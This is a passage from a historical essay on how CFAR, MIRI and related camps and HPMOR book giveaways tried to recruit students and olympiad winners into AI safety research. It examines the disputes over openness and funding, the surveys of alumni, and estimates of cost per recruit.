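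Zhang answers that SPARC does not push students. "We expose them to good ideas," he told Davey, and he said he thought this was a healthier way to mentor. He said the same about effective altruism in particular, and the camp encourages students to do good in whatever field they choose. In 2017 the camp made half its classes optional at a former student's suggestion, and the rooms stayed full. Davey takes this as a sign that students liked the culture. They probably did, although students who didn't want to be the only ones missing a class would also have attended.

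Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, considered various downsides to recruiting younger people and found none decisive. He thought many effective altruists had become too pessimistic about it because of failed attempts that were not entirely relevant, and that it could be competitive with recruiting undergraduates. He was judging whether the outreach was worth doing overall, which it could be even if a programme treated some of its students badly. The former ESPR participant knew people who had had quite negative experiences there, related much more to the rationality teaching than to effective altruism, which the camp did not strongly emphasise.

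The organisers' best defence is probably that a student who hears about AI risk at 16 will not choose a job for at least five years. In that time she can read the critics, study something else or lose interest. The camp has also taught her to look for biases, including her teachers'. Alumni events and residencies weaken this defence somewhat because they keep her in contact with the same people, though she is usually an adult by then. A $50,000 scholarship weakens it more, because it is hard to be sceptical of people who have just paid for a large part of your education.

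Some newer camps avoid the problem of disclosure by putting AI in their names. The ESPR team's Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) takes students aged 16 to 21. In *Apply now to rationality camps ESPR and PAIR*, the team said it would teach how current AI systems work and prepare students to think about AI independently and develop their own research ideas. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* presents both camps, so applicants and their parents can choose between one about reasoning and one about AI.

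## 2015 to 2020: CFAR recruits openly for AI safety

In July 2015, CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a free three-week course for people who might do technical research on making very intelligent machines safe. MIRI paid for it. The programme was openly about AI risk, though CFAR still called itself cause-neutral at the time. The ESPR team did not put AI in the name of a camp until years later.

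The programme was a last-minute idea, and the organisers would run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They said they couldn't have planned it a year earlier. People had begun to take AI risk more seriously, and mathematicians who would once have been hard to interest were applying. The organisers also thought working for MIRI would now do less damage to CFAR's image and broad appeal. This suggests that CFAR had kept AI in the background partly because the subject might put people off.

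MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme, according to its *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The programme had at least 14 participants, so at most about one in five became MIRI researchers. The full-time recruit was evidently Scott Garrabrant. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) named him as one of two new researchers MIRI could hire thanks to its fundraiser and summer workshops.

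Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student in mathematics. He told CFAR that he had been choosing between MIRI and an academic post, and that the programme made him commit to MIRI and finish his PhD in five months. Without it, he thought he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the academic post. At MIRI he led the work on logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares called it MIRI's most important result in five years. MIRI (2016) acknowledged in a public question session that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found the preliminary results unimpressive, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the finished work important.

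Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, was also interested in AI safety before he came. He had assumed he needed several more years of study before he could contribute. The programme persuaded him to start at once, and he became a research associate at MIRI.

MIRI added four full-time researchers in 2015. Garrabrant came through the summer programme, and Taylor and LaVictoire had been to ordinary CFAR workshops. Critch had helped found CFAR, so he doesn't count as one of its recruits. Soares thought that if any of MIRI's researchers had not joined, the team would most likely have been smaller, because MIRI couldn't find enough suitable people. He also estimated that what the staff had learned from CFAR accounted for 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output. For a team of six, that equals the work of 0.3 to 0.6 of a researcher.

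### The announcement of December 2016

On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. She wrote that CFAR cared a lot about this work and believed it was limited more by "collective epistemology", meaning how well people form beliefs together, than by a shortage of supporters. CFAR would therefore try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups already tackling existential risk.

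Salamon had three groups in mind: AI researchers and students who cared about the danger, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how to think well about a subject as confusing as AI safety. She asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or "be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who also had bad rationality skills". In a footnote, she explained that "we believe" described how CFAR would act as an organisation and that its staff could privately disagree.

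She called the strategy "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Signal-boosting means spreading a message, in this case CFAR's current opinions about AI. Salamon admitted that this was tempting but thought it would not help much, because making AI safe is a research problem and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there". CFAR would spread general thinking skills instead. The Brier score measures how accurate a prediction was:

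Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains, and someone who gives it 40% scores 0.36. As Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments, a lower score is better, so boosting it would mean making people less accurate.

His more serious complaint was that Brier scores barely distinguish between very small probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, although the second person was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, gives them about 4.6 and 13.8. This matters to people who study unlikely disasters, because the difference between those probabilities could affect whether a danger is worth spending a career on.

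Two weeks after the announcement, Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, wrote that the mission was now partly focused on AI safety and invited people to discuss the change. Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She thought this was totally different from what Zolayvar had written, but admitted that she hadn't found a clear way to explain it.

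She probably meant that people learn to think better when they are curious about thinking itself, and that those who learn this way will be more useful on AI. In a note she added to the announcement and later deleted, she said CFAR would still hold some exploratory workshops not planned around AI, because play helps develop the whole art. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2009 about handing out flyers. But CFAR still had to decide how to divide its staff and money between curious people and AI researchers, and it couldn't work that out from the formula.

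### Objections and replies

A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps made the most detailed objection. If CFAR's staff were committed to AI risk, worked mostly with people in that field and socialised with rationalists who agreed with them, they would be strongly tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported their view. Suppose CFAR tries out one exercise that teaches people to take small chances of enormous harm seriously, and another that teaches them to distrust long chains of argument. Both correct real mistakes, but instructors who already worry about AI may feel that the first is working and the second is making people dismissive, and so drop the second.

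The lawyer added that CFAR would find it hard to discover such a mistake, because even experts can't easily tell whether the danger from AI has fallen, whereas anyone can check progress on climate change by looking up the average global temperature. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to spend half its effort on seminars for AI researchers and objected only to making AI the whole mission. A defender of the change replied that a full commitment would help staff, donors and participants plan together, because each would know the others shared the goal.

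Nine days after the announcement, Salamon answered several of her critics in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). She said CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, even if it might lead them to what CFAR considered the wrong conclusion, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers with other views. As a general rule, she added, CFAR should do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known", meaning that a workshop should work just as well if participants know exactly what the organisers are trying to do.

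One reader illustrated the promise with a libertarian who asks a social democrat about a government policy. The social democrat could tell him only what supports her own position, or everything relevant she knows. CFAR was promising to at least attempt the second. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that instructors will hide evidence. It is less reassuring about the lawyer's main worry, because instructors can be completely open about the methods they have and still never look for ones that would challenge them.

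Another commenter agreed that AI safety was important but expected the new focus to increase the pressure on newcomers to accept this without thinking it through. The commenter would have been much happier with a general rationality organisation that had AI safety as one of its projects, even if its activities were almost the same. Salamon said the framing mattered and then deleted her note, which had called CFAR's aim "explicitly AI Safety".

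Another commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had really enjoyed a CFAR workshop that May but was very sceptical of MIRI's work. The commenter had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", and disliked being associated with AI safety because of its image. They might not have attended if CFAR had been openly focused on AI.

Several people wanted a cause-neutral organisation to survive in some form. One suggested leaving CFAR as it was and starting a new body for AI, as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for two good organisations. She said the ordinary workshops would continue, partly because she valued an independent rationality community and partly because CFAR needed the fees. Galef was starting a small project called Convergence, which would take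 no position on AI. It would help effective altruists and people in technology or universities hold "double crux" conversations, in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

Readers also questioned CFAR's choice of pupils. In a comment on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, one asked what evidence there was that the people CFAR trained were unusually well placed to help the world, compared with equally intelligent people in other rich countries. Another doubted that AI experts needed rationality lessons, since they had already succeeded at something difficult.

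One commenter answered with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. He was writing a textbook on judgement with a team of experts, and they expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. So experts can reason badly about their own work. But another commenter pointed out that the story also counts against teaching rationality, because Kahneman knew about the fallacy and still fell for it.

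CFAR did lose some donors over the change. The lawyer expected to stop giving, and the donor who had already held money back over CFAR's favoured causes now refused to give "even 1 cent". Others promised to continue. In the winter fundraiser a year later, CFAR raised $768,000 from individuals, the most in its history, according to CFAR's *Fundraising and Leadership Updates*. Open Philanthropy renewed its grant, and another funder gave $800,000 towards a permanent venue. This money more than made up for whatever CFAR lost from donors who wanted a cause-neutral organisation.

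### What the change meant for the indirect plan

One commenter, who thought CFAR had now built up a base of people who liked it, suspected that AI safety had been its "endgame all along". Salamon's words partly support this. She wrote that CFAR had been thinking about AI safety, and "backchaining partly from it" (working backward from a goal to what has to happen first), since before the subject became popular.

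But for several years, two of CFAR's four founders were apparently building something different from what Salamon had in mind. She acknowledged that Valentine Smith and Julia Galef had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation, and said that she had "goofed this up" with them in particular. She blamed poor planning, as when someone promises to finish a project by Tuesday and then doesn't. This seems believable, although it is her own account.

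Her rule about openness also counts against the earlier arrangement. If people like the May guest came partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, the old approach worked better when guests knew less about CFAR's link to AI. But that guest knew the two organisations shared staff and an office, so nobody had made much effort to hide the connection.

Under the new mission, Salamon still believed, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2009, that AI risk was so confusing that people needed to think unusually well to make progress on it. But he had wanted to teach people to think clearly before interesting them in AI risk, and she now wanted to find people who already cared about it and teach them to think more clearly. Such people were easier to find by then. President Obama and The Economist were discussing AI safety, and more than 8,000 people had signed the open letter that came out of the Puerto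 Rico conference.

One supporter summed up the old approach as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" and worried that fewer people would now come. Someone replied that this was fine if those who came were better suited to AI safety. Whether it was a good trade depends on how many of CFAR's earlier successes were people unfamiliar with AI safety when they first came.

### CFAR's count of its own results

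At the end of 2017, CFAR (2017) published its most thorough study of its effect on alumni. It had surveyed them in May 2016 and June 2017, asking whether and how CFAR had increased the good they did. Staff then read the answers and counted the people whose current path looked valuable and substantially better than their old one, and for whom CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 (18%) met all three conditions.

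| Main kind of work | Alumni counted | Doing AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism and AI organisations | 19 | some |
| MIRI staff and collaborators | 15 | many |
| CFAR, SPARC and ESPR | 13 | no |
| On the way to technical AI safety | 28 | not yet |
| On other effective altruist career paths | 27 | few, if any |
| Leading local groups | 17 | no |
| Donating | 32 | no |
| Other | 8 | unclear |

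Most of the 159 were not AI safety researchers. The first row includes people at GiveWell and the careers charity 80,000 Hours as well as at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the second could include MIRI's office staff. A reasonable guess is that 15 to 20 of them were AI safety researchers by mid-2017, about 2% of all alumni. The 28 people on their way might eventually have more than doubled that number. The largest group was donors, who counted if they had given at least $5,000 more than they would have without CFAR, or planned similar giving.

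The true number of people who met the conditions could be higher than 159, because about half the alumni didn't fill in the survey and about a quarter of those who did gave too little detail to count. It could also be lower, because alumni who liked CFAR may have given it too much credit, and the people judging their answers worked at CFAR.

CFAR tried to deal with this by looking more closely at its most impressive alumni. It requested interviews with 29 of them whose paths it thought it had plausibly affected, and two didn't respond or didn't want a profile. The interviewers asked what each person would be doing if CFAR hadn't existed. This wording was clever because a polite interviewee who wants to sound positive will say he would still be doing something valuable, which gives CFAR less credit. CFAR concluded that it hadn't much affected the paths of five of the remaining 27. If the survey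 count of 159 were overstated to the same degree, the correct figure would be about 130.

Of the 22 people left, 12 were included because of their work on AI safety, nine in technical roles and three in others. All 12 had known about AI safety before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR may still have made a real difference to them, as it seems to have done for Garrabrant, but it mostly helped people who were already focused on AI safety. The other four, for whom it was not yet a major focus, are closer to what Yudkowsky had wanted.

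Indirect recruitment may still have worked. Some of the 12 may have learned about AI risk from the Sequences or HPMOR before they came to CFAR. People already interested in AI when they came to CFAR also had a head start, and someone who first heard of the danger at a workshop in 2015 might have needed until 2020 to get a research job. CFAR partly allowed for this by including 12 of the 22 mainly for what it expected them to do in future.

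The full count is more favorable to the open workshops. CFAR counted a change of direction for 32% of alumni who had already been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community, and for 14% of the rest. The overall rate was 18%, so about a fifth of alumni must have been involved beforehand. Newcomers were less likely to change direction, but there were so many of them that they probably accounted for about 100 of the 159 changes. The changes include donations and all kinds of careers, so they are weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

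Special AI programmes made up about a ninth of CFAR's programmes, but four of the nine technical researchers said an AI programme had been the most influential part of their time with CFAR. Staff also rated from 0.1 to 10 how much good each change was likely to do, and by that measure people who attended an AI programme improved about 3.3 times as much as people at an ordinary workshop.

Some of this advantage surely comes from selection. MSFP also lasted several times as long as a normal workshop, so the advantage per day of teaching would be smaller. CFAR couldn't tell how well its 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers had worked, because the workshop was meant to make them more careful thinkers and they didn't need to change jobs. CFAR recognised that it might also have missed harm, since the 22 would not include someone who would have done excellent work elsewhere but did something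 less useful because of CFAR.

### The summer fellows and AIRCS

MIRI and CFAR held MSFP every summer from 2015 to 2019, under the name AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in 2017. The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days of joint work on research problems. The last three days included forecasting practice and one-to-one talks with MIRI's researchers. Rationality took up a third of the twelve working days and still came first, as in Yudkowsky's original plan, but everyone knew from the start that the course would lead to AI.

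MIRI said that the programme had been useful for identifying future employees, but that its main purpose was to develop participants' problem-solving skills and give them a crash course in MIRI's research. By 2019, the programme was looking for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers with a serious interest in the technical problem, according to CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019). Participants would learn to notice gaps in arguments, study the main disagreements about AI, and try to make progress on open questions. The programme was aimed especially at people interested in embedded agency, the problem of how a machine should reason about a world it is part of. Food and lodging were free.

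The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS), which began in February 2018, were shorter and more frequent. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of rationality teaching and discussion of how to forecast AI, where different people think the technical problems lie, and what research might help. The workshops had about 15 participants, compared with about 23 at an ordinary CFAR workshop, to leave more time for individual conversations. MIRI and CFAR held six to nine a year, so roughly 90 to 135 people could have attended annually. If all five summer programmes stayed near the size of the 2016 group, two years of AIRCS would have reached many more potential researchers than the five combined.

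MIRI covered the direct costs and lent some of its researchers as staff. One of them handled admissions, taught classes and did most of MIRI's technical interviews, and spent about half their working time on recruitment and outreach. This was a large commitment for an organisation with so few researchers, since they could have spent that time on technical work.

MIRI also used AIRCS to assess people for jobs. A candidate named Arthur wrote in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* that MIRI should warn candidates that parts of the workshop would be awkward for them, since they attended alongside people who had not come for a job. The recruiter believed he or she had given this warning and was surprised that Arthur hadn't expected the awkwardness. AIRCS was not only for hiring, as the organisers also hoped that participants would find AI safety work elsewhere. Still, such a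 workshop works best when participants voice their doubts openly, which is hard to do in front of someone who might hire them.

In 2021 someone guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. A member of CFAR replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. A former colleague said that between 2015 and 2018 most of CFAR's effort had gone into other things, although staff looked out for promising people at the ordinary workshops. After that, AIRCS grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. It stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume, mainly because MIRI had ended the research projects it had been hiring for.

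## 2019 to 2026: giving HPMOR to olympiad winners

By 2019, anyone who applied to the summer programme run by MIRI and CFAR knew it was about AI. Meanwhile, some of HPMOR's fans were trying the older, indirect approach on teenagers who win mathematics competitions, a group the Singularity Institute had wanted to attract since at least 2010. Two of these fans, both called Mikhail, planned to give these students printed copies of the novel. Mikhail Yagudin asked effective altruist donors to pay for copies as prizes at two international contests. Mikhail Samin had money from a Russian crowdfunding campaign, and his project became much larger. The two projects were unconnected, though people have confused them.

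### The 2019 proposal

Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and gives them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. In April 2019 its managers recommended a grant of $28,000. Contest organisers would hand out the books at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv that month, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg in 2020. Everyone who had qualified to take part would get a set, not only the "winners" mentioned in the project's title. That meant about 200 students at the first contest and 450 at the second. The grant came to $43 for each set of four hardbacks, which total about 2,000 pages. Yagudin called this an upper limit and expected the Kyiv sets to cost $34 to $40.

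He wrote in his application that the gift would let effective altruists or rationalists make initial contact with these students. The books could come with a leaflet by CFAR, and he hoped that SPARC and ESPR would take in some of the readers who wanted more.

Oliver Habryka, the manager who made the case for the grant, wrote that many of the community's top people had found it through HPMOR, including some of the fund's managers and some of that round's grantees. He also thought the book taught scientific thinking unusually well, because readers follow a character who makes a prediction and drops the theory when the prediction fails. Olympiad contestants seemed to him an ideal audience because they are very intelligent and most haven't yet chosen a university, so a new idea can still change their plans.

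His first argument leaves out the readers who finished HPMOR and went into unrelated careers, because a fund manager in the Bay Area never meets them. If 50 of his colleagues came through HPMOR, that could be 50 out of 5,000 readers or 50 out of 500,000, and the case for printing more copies is much stronger if it is 5,000.

Habryka said the team was the weakest part of the case for the grant. He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, but he was reassured that the team was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind the successful Russian printing. Samin, who ran that printing, later said the team had not coordinated with his group and that he was surprised to learn of the grant.

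### The argument over the grant

The recommendation drew a long complaint on the EA Forum. The critic said that effective altruists claim to follow evidence and careful analysis, but that neither supported this grant. The critic argued that if the aim was to interest students in effective altruism, several books about it were cheaper and more relevant, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the critic said, olympiad contestants needed it least. The critic also thought a newcomer who saw charity money spent on Harry Potter fan fiction would lose faith in the whole movement.

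On the first point, Yagudin said that the organisers he had contacted had read HPMOR and were willing to give it as a prize, and he doubted they would have accepted a book about effective altruism. Habryka agreed, and added that students would see such a book as an attempt to recruit them. On the second point, a defender of the grant replied that solving set problems is a different skill from judging which problems matter. He had known fellow students at Oxford who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics or explain what they had done.

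Habryka also denied that recruitment was the aim. He thought it would be wrong to try to persuade high-school students to join the community, and wanted to help them think better and consider the long-term future. Another supporter said it would be fine if readers thought independently and decided that effective altruism had major flaws. These views seem sincere, but they fit awkwardly with the rest of the case. The first evidence Habryka gave for the book was that it had brought people into the community, and the application offered initial contact with gifted students. As at the early CFAR, the people involved wanted to teach thinking for its own sake and also expected recruits.

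Yagudin said he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist because he was wary of the risk to the movement's reputation. Under Salamon's 2016 rule about openness, the organisers should have been told that the sponsors hoped to meet their contestants. The students would at least have learned something from the leaflet.

Supporters of the idea disagreed about whether to give away the whole book. Some thought 2,000 unrequested pages would scare students off and preferred a booklet of the first 17 or so chapters, like the one CFAR was said to use. Habryka had tried both and found that the booklets generally did worse. He had lent his full set to at least five people, of whom perhaps one would have read the book from a link. One commenter liked printed copies partly because people feel they ought to read a gift. Yagudin had no time to compare formats before Kyiv but promised to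 consider the advice for St Petersburg.

### Who paid

The Long-Term Future Fund never paid for the books. Its managers could only recommend grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that held the money, had to approve them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the official record of the round, explains that the Centre had not yet decided when a private donor offered to fund the project instead. The managers' original announcement lists Yagudin among the recipients because they published it before the Centre's checks. The official record omits his $28,000 and a $20,000 grant to somebody else, so its total is $875,150 rather than the $923,150 announced.

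The fund does not name the donor, and it is unclear how much of the money Yagudin spent. The 2020 olympiad took place remotely because of the pandemic, so there was no prize-giving in St Petersburg where the 450 sets of books could be handed out. Samin thought the grant recipients should have returned most of the money. If only the Kyiv half went ahead, its 200 sets would have cost about $7,000 to $8,000.

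### The Russian edition

Samin describes his campaign to print HPMOR in Russian as the most funded in Russian crowdfunding history. It raised 11 million roubles, according to prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, a translation of the organisers' announcement. The organisers printed 21,000 three-volume sets, or 63,000 books. About 11,000 sets went to backers. They had also promised sets to students who won olympiads, and began sending these in December 2022.

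Copyright prevented Samin from selling the remaining copies. A new Russian law against LGBT content in books gave him a reason to hurry, since it was unclear whether HPMOR violated it. When he asked the EA Forum how to use the copies, he said he hoped that able students would read the book, share it with friends and pick up some of its values. Emails would then introduce them to effective altruism and to particular problems they might work on. Samin was describing a plan for indirect recruitment while carrying it out. Yudkowsky left no statement as explicit from the years when he was writing the novel.

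Winners could also ask for a book directly about the dangers of AI, *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and some received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. By the time Samin had sent HPMOR to about 400 winners, about 250 of them had also asked for Russell's book.

By January 2025 the list had grown to about 1,500 winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. Samin wrote in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025) that more than 60 of them had medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad or its counterpart in informatics. He had their contact details but no time to use them, and the other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. The only follow-up so far had been an email telling some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, the scholarship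 programme that closed in 2023. A couple of them became fellows.

Samin wanted a Russian-speaking researcher to go through the medallists one by one, send the promising ones a short summary of the danger from AI and offer them a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of the researcher's time than most technical work on AI safety. That seems reasonable if the chance of even one medallist entering the field and staying for years is not tiny. If each medallist took two hours, including the call, all 60 would take three working weeks, far less time than the field would gain from one such recruit.

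One reader said the plan "screams 'cult tactic'", because it identified valuable targets and got them to help the movement. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose to. This is a good defence of telling them about AI, and a phone call about AI risk is at least open about its subject. The objection is stronger against the earlier step, if a student gave an address to receive a novel and didn't expect a call about a career.

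The people Samin hoped to reach also disagreed about the plan. One International Mathematical Olympiad medallist saw no value in giving the book to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were such a useful audience. Another, who had entered AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, called the plan extremely reasonable.

As evidence, Samin said that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety got into it because of the book. He also mentioned a gold medallist in informatics who had just contacted him and was working through ARENA, a course in technical AI safety skills. If he is right about the people of Russian origin, HPMOR had a large influence on a small national group. But most of them presumably read it before he began sending copies to olympiad winners, so their example shows the influence of the book and its online translation rather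 than the effect of the gifts.

By then the gifts may have introduced few winners to the story. Every winner who got a copy had asked for one, sometimes after already reading the book, and Samin believed that a fairly high share of pupils at Russia's specialist science schools knew of it. The country's largest broker had used it in a New Year advertisement. When a student had already read the book online, the main effect of the gift was to give Samin the student's email address.

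He looked for other uses for the remaining copies. About 2,100 went to public libraries that requested them. A volunteer wrote a small hacking puzzle for finalists in the national cybersecurity olympiad who hadn't won, and sent books to those who solved it. About 6,000 copies were still left in January 2025.

### Bangalore

Aditya Arpitha Prasad, who works on AI safety in India, applied for a grant to give out copies of HPMOR in Bangalore. He applied to the 2024 grants programme run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander wrote that a surprising number of people come to the rationalist and effective altruist communities through HPMOR, and that somebody had calculated that giving out copies was a very cheap way to bring in more. He turned the application down because many people were angry about charity money going on fan fiction the last time someone tried this,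 and he wrote that he hates it when people get angry at him.

The 2019 dispute thus led Alexander to refuse a later project a grant, although he apparently thought the idea might well work. He suggested an impact market instead. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* explains that applicants who got no grant could join this market, in which investors pay for a project now and a charitable funder may buy their shares later if it turns out well. Alexander said he might buy the shares if someone produced evidence that the project had done good. Prasad raised $1,000 this way, in eight purchases of between $10 and $500.

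He spent about $1,305 on 196 copies, apparently of the first volume only, since he planned to ask readers later whether they wanted the second volume. The first batch cost less than half as much per copy as the second, but its quality was poor. About a hundred copies went to students at two technical universities in Delhi, where he gave talks on the risks from advanced AI, and others went to people at an AI safety meetup. Because the students had just heard a direct pitch when they received the novel, it would be hard to credit the book for recruiting any of them.

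Prasad had not expected HPMOR to produce researchers quickly. He would have chosen Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* for that. He thought the novel got people interested in careful thinking and in the community. An interest in AI safety might follow, he thought, but nobody should force it. He also worried that readers who felt pushed towards AI would resent it.

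When he closed the project in 2025, he reported that a few readers had loved the book but that the idea "does not scale easily". He had expected recipients to suggest friends who would enjoy it, but few did. People were also slower to fill in his feedback form than he had hoped, and handing out the copies sometimes felt forced. Giving out copies went better at elite universities and at events for people already close to the community, who were also the most likely to find HPMOR without him.

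### What a copy costs and what it would have to achieve

A giveaway pays for itself if enough recipients become AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have. The share it needs is

break-even rate = cost per copy ÷ value of one extra researcher

The Long-Term Future Fund's other grants can be used to estimate the value of a recruit. In the round in which its managers recommended the books, the fund gave $30,000 each to several individual researchers, so it evidently thought a limited period of one person's research was worth at least that much. At $43 a set, Yagudin's plan would have needed about 1 recruit per 700 recipients (43 ÷ 30,000) to break even.

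Eleven million roubles for 21,000 Russian copies is about 520 roubles each, or $8 at 65 roubles to the dollar, roughly the rate in the late 2010s. Some of that money paid for postage to backers, so printing alone cost less. Samin put delivery to a winner's door at about $5, for a total of $13. But since the copies are already printed and he can't sell them, only the $5 matters when deciding whether to post another one.

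| Project | Copies | Cost per copy | Break-even rate | Extra researchers needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagudin's plan, both contests | 650 | $43 | 1 in 700 | 0.93 |
| Russian edition, printing and delivery | 1,500 | $13 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.65 |
| Russian edition, delivery only | 1,500 | $5 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.25 |
| Bangalore | 196 | $6.66 | 1 in 4,500 | 0.04 |

These targets are low, but not everyone who gets a book reads it. If a fifth of Yagudin's contestants had finished HPMOR, 1 in 140 of those readers would have had to become a researcher because of it. At that rate, 100,000 ordinary readers would have produced about 700 researchers, more than the number of technical posts in the field in 2025. Olympiad contestants would have to be much easier to recruit than HPMOR's readers in general. That is possible, since they have the right skills, but it is a lot to assume. The Russian edition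 needs a much lower rate, and its recipients had asked for the book.

The $30,000 yardstick could be too high, because a recruit still needs a salary and the funder gains only the value of the work minus the pay. If the fund thought a researcher's work was worth $40,000 and had to pay $30,000 for it, finding that researcher was worth only $10,000, and all the break-even rates would be three times as high. The yardstick could also be too low, because $30,000 pays for about a year of work, while a recruit of 18 might stay in the field for decades.

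In September 2025, Alexander used a far higher value for AI talent, based on what Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were paying, and guessed that HPMOR had brought Yudkowsky a few billion dollars' worth of free labour. At $3 million per researcher, Yagudin's plan would have been worth funding if it had a 1% chance of recruiting one person. But those salaries reflect what engineers are worth to companies that build AI, and safety research could be worth much more or much less.

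The table also leaves out the organisers' time, which matters most for the smallest project. If Prasad spent 100 hours on it and his time was worth $30 an hour, the cost per copy including his time was about $22, more than three times the figure shown.

### What the ratings show

Samin's *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (1 May 2026) reported that over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. Samin let the AI model Claude build a page from his statistics, and warned that some details other than the data might be wrong. The post doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, and it reports nothing about their views on AI or their careers.

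The response rate matters a lot. If, hypothetically, 300 of 1,500 winners answered and 160 gave the top mark, that would be 53% of respondents but only 11% of recipients. People who love a novel are more likely to reply than people who gave up on it. All the winners had also requested their copies, so many probably liked the book before it arrived.

The ratings are weak evidence against an older worry, that HPMOR's scientific mistakes would drive away the students the institute wanted. At least some strong science students evidently love the book. But students who had already tried it and disliked it would not have asked for a copy, so the ratings don't measure how common they are.

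The ratings are very weak evidence of recruitment. A student can give HPMOR the top rating because of its plot and go on to study chemistry. Most of the LessWrong members surveyed in 2012 had read at least part of the book, but only a small minority ranked AI as the most likely catastrophe. The 250 requests for *Human Compatible* are better evidence because those students chose a book about AI, though they may just have wanted a free book.

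Samin could learn more from his existing list by inviting a random half of the 1,500 winners to an introductory AI safety course and counting how many from each half had enrolled a year later. If 5% of the invited half and 1% of the others enrolled, that would be about 38 people against 8, a difference too large to put down to chance. Everyone on the list has the book, so this would measure the effect of the invitation, not the novel. To test the novel, he would have to withhold copies from some of the students who ask for one in future and compare the two groups later. When he published the ratings, he still had about 5,500 sets and was asking for ideas about what to do with them and the people on his list.

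## 2014 to 2026: people repelled, harmed or drawn into building AI

People who walk away from a book or a community, like the students who never asked Samin for a copy of HPMOR, seldom appear in its surveys. Rationalist groups did draw more negative answers in a later survey, but it probably missed people who left after one meeting.

### People put off

Some critics were unlikely to join AI safety in any case. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, calls the rationalist subculture an often racist cult and sums up HPMOR as Harry defeating Voldemort with facts and logic. He also doubts that intelligence exists as a distinct property, so he probably wouldn't have researched superintelligent machines whatever Yudkowsky had written.

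Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, irritated even a reviewer who agrees with them that AI development must stop at some point until somebody knows how to make it safe. The reviewer, writing in Transformer's *Book Review*, found the book "unbearably smug" and thought its lapses into the style of a fantasy novel made Yudkowsky and Soares look less competent. One commenter found it quite readable, but said that years of reading the Sequences might have helped.

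The guest at CFAR's May 2016 workshop who disliked AI safety's image was most afraid that friends would respond, "oh, the basilisk people?" Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. The guest liked the community's teaching, still followed MIRI's research and was prepared to be convinced, but the community's reputation was an obstacle.

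### The charge of a hidden agenda

The charge against CFAR is that between 2012 and December 2016 it sold workshops and raised donations for general lessons in reasoning, without telling the public that several of its organisers also hoped to steer people towards AI risk. Its early website described a community of "tens of thousands" who would use rationality to improve their own decisions and the world. CFAR has taught 1,317 people. In 2015 a donor who gave $100 for the second time wrote, "Let's raise that sanity waterline!", using Yudkowsky's phrase for the general level of reasoning in society.

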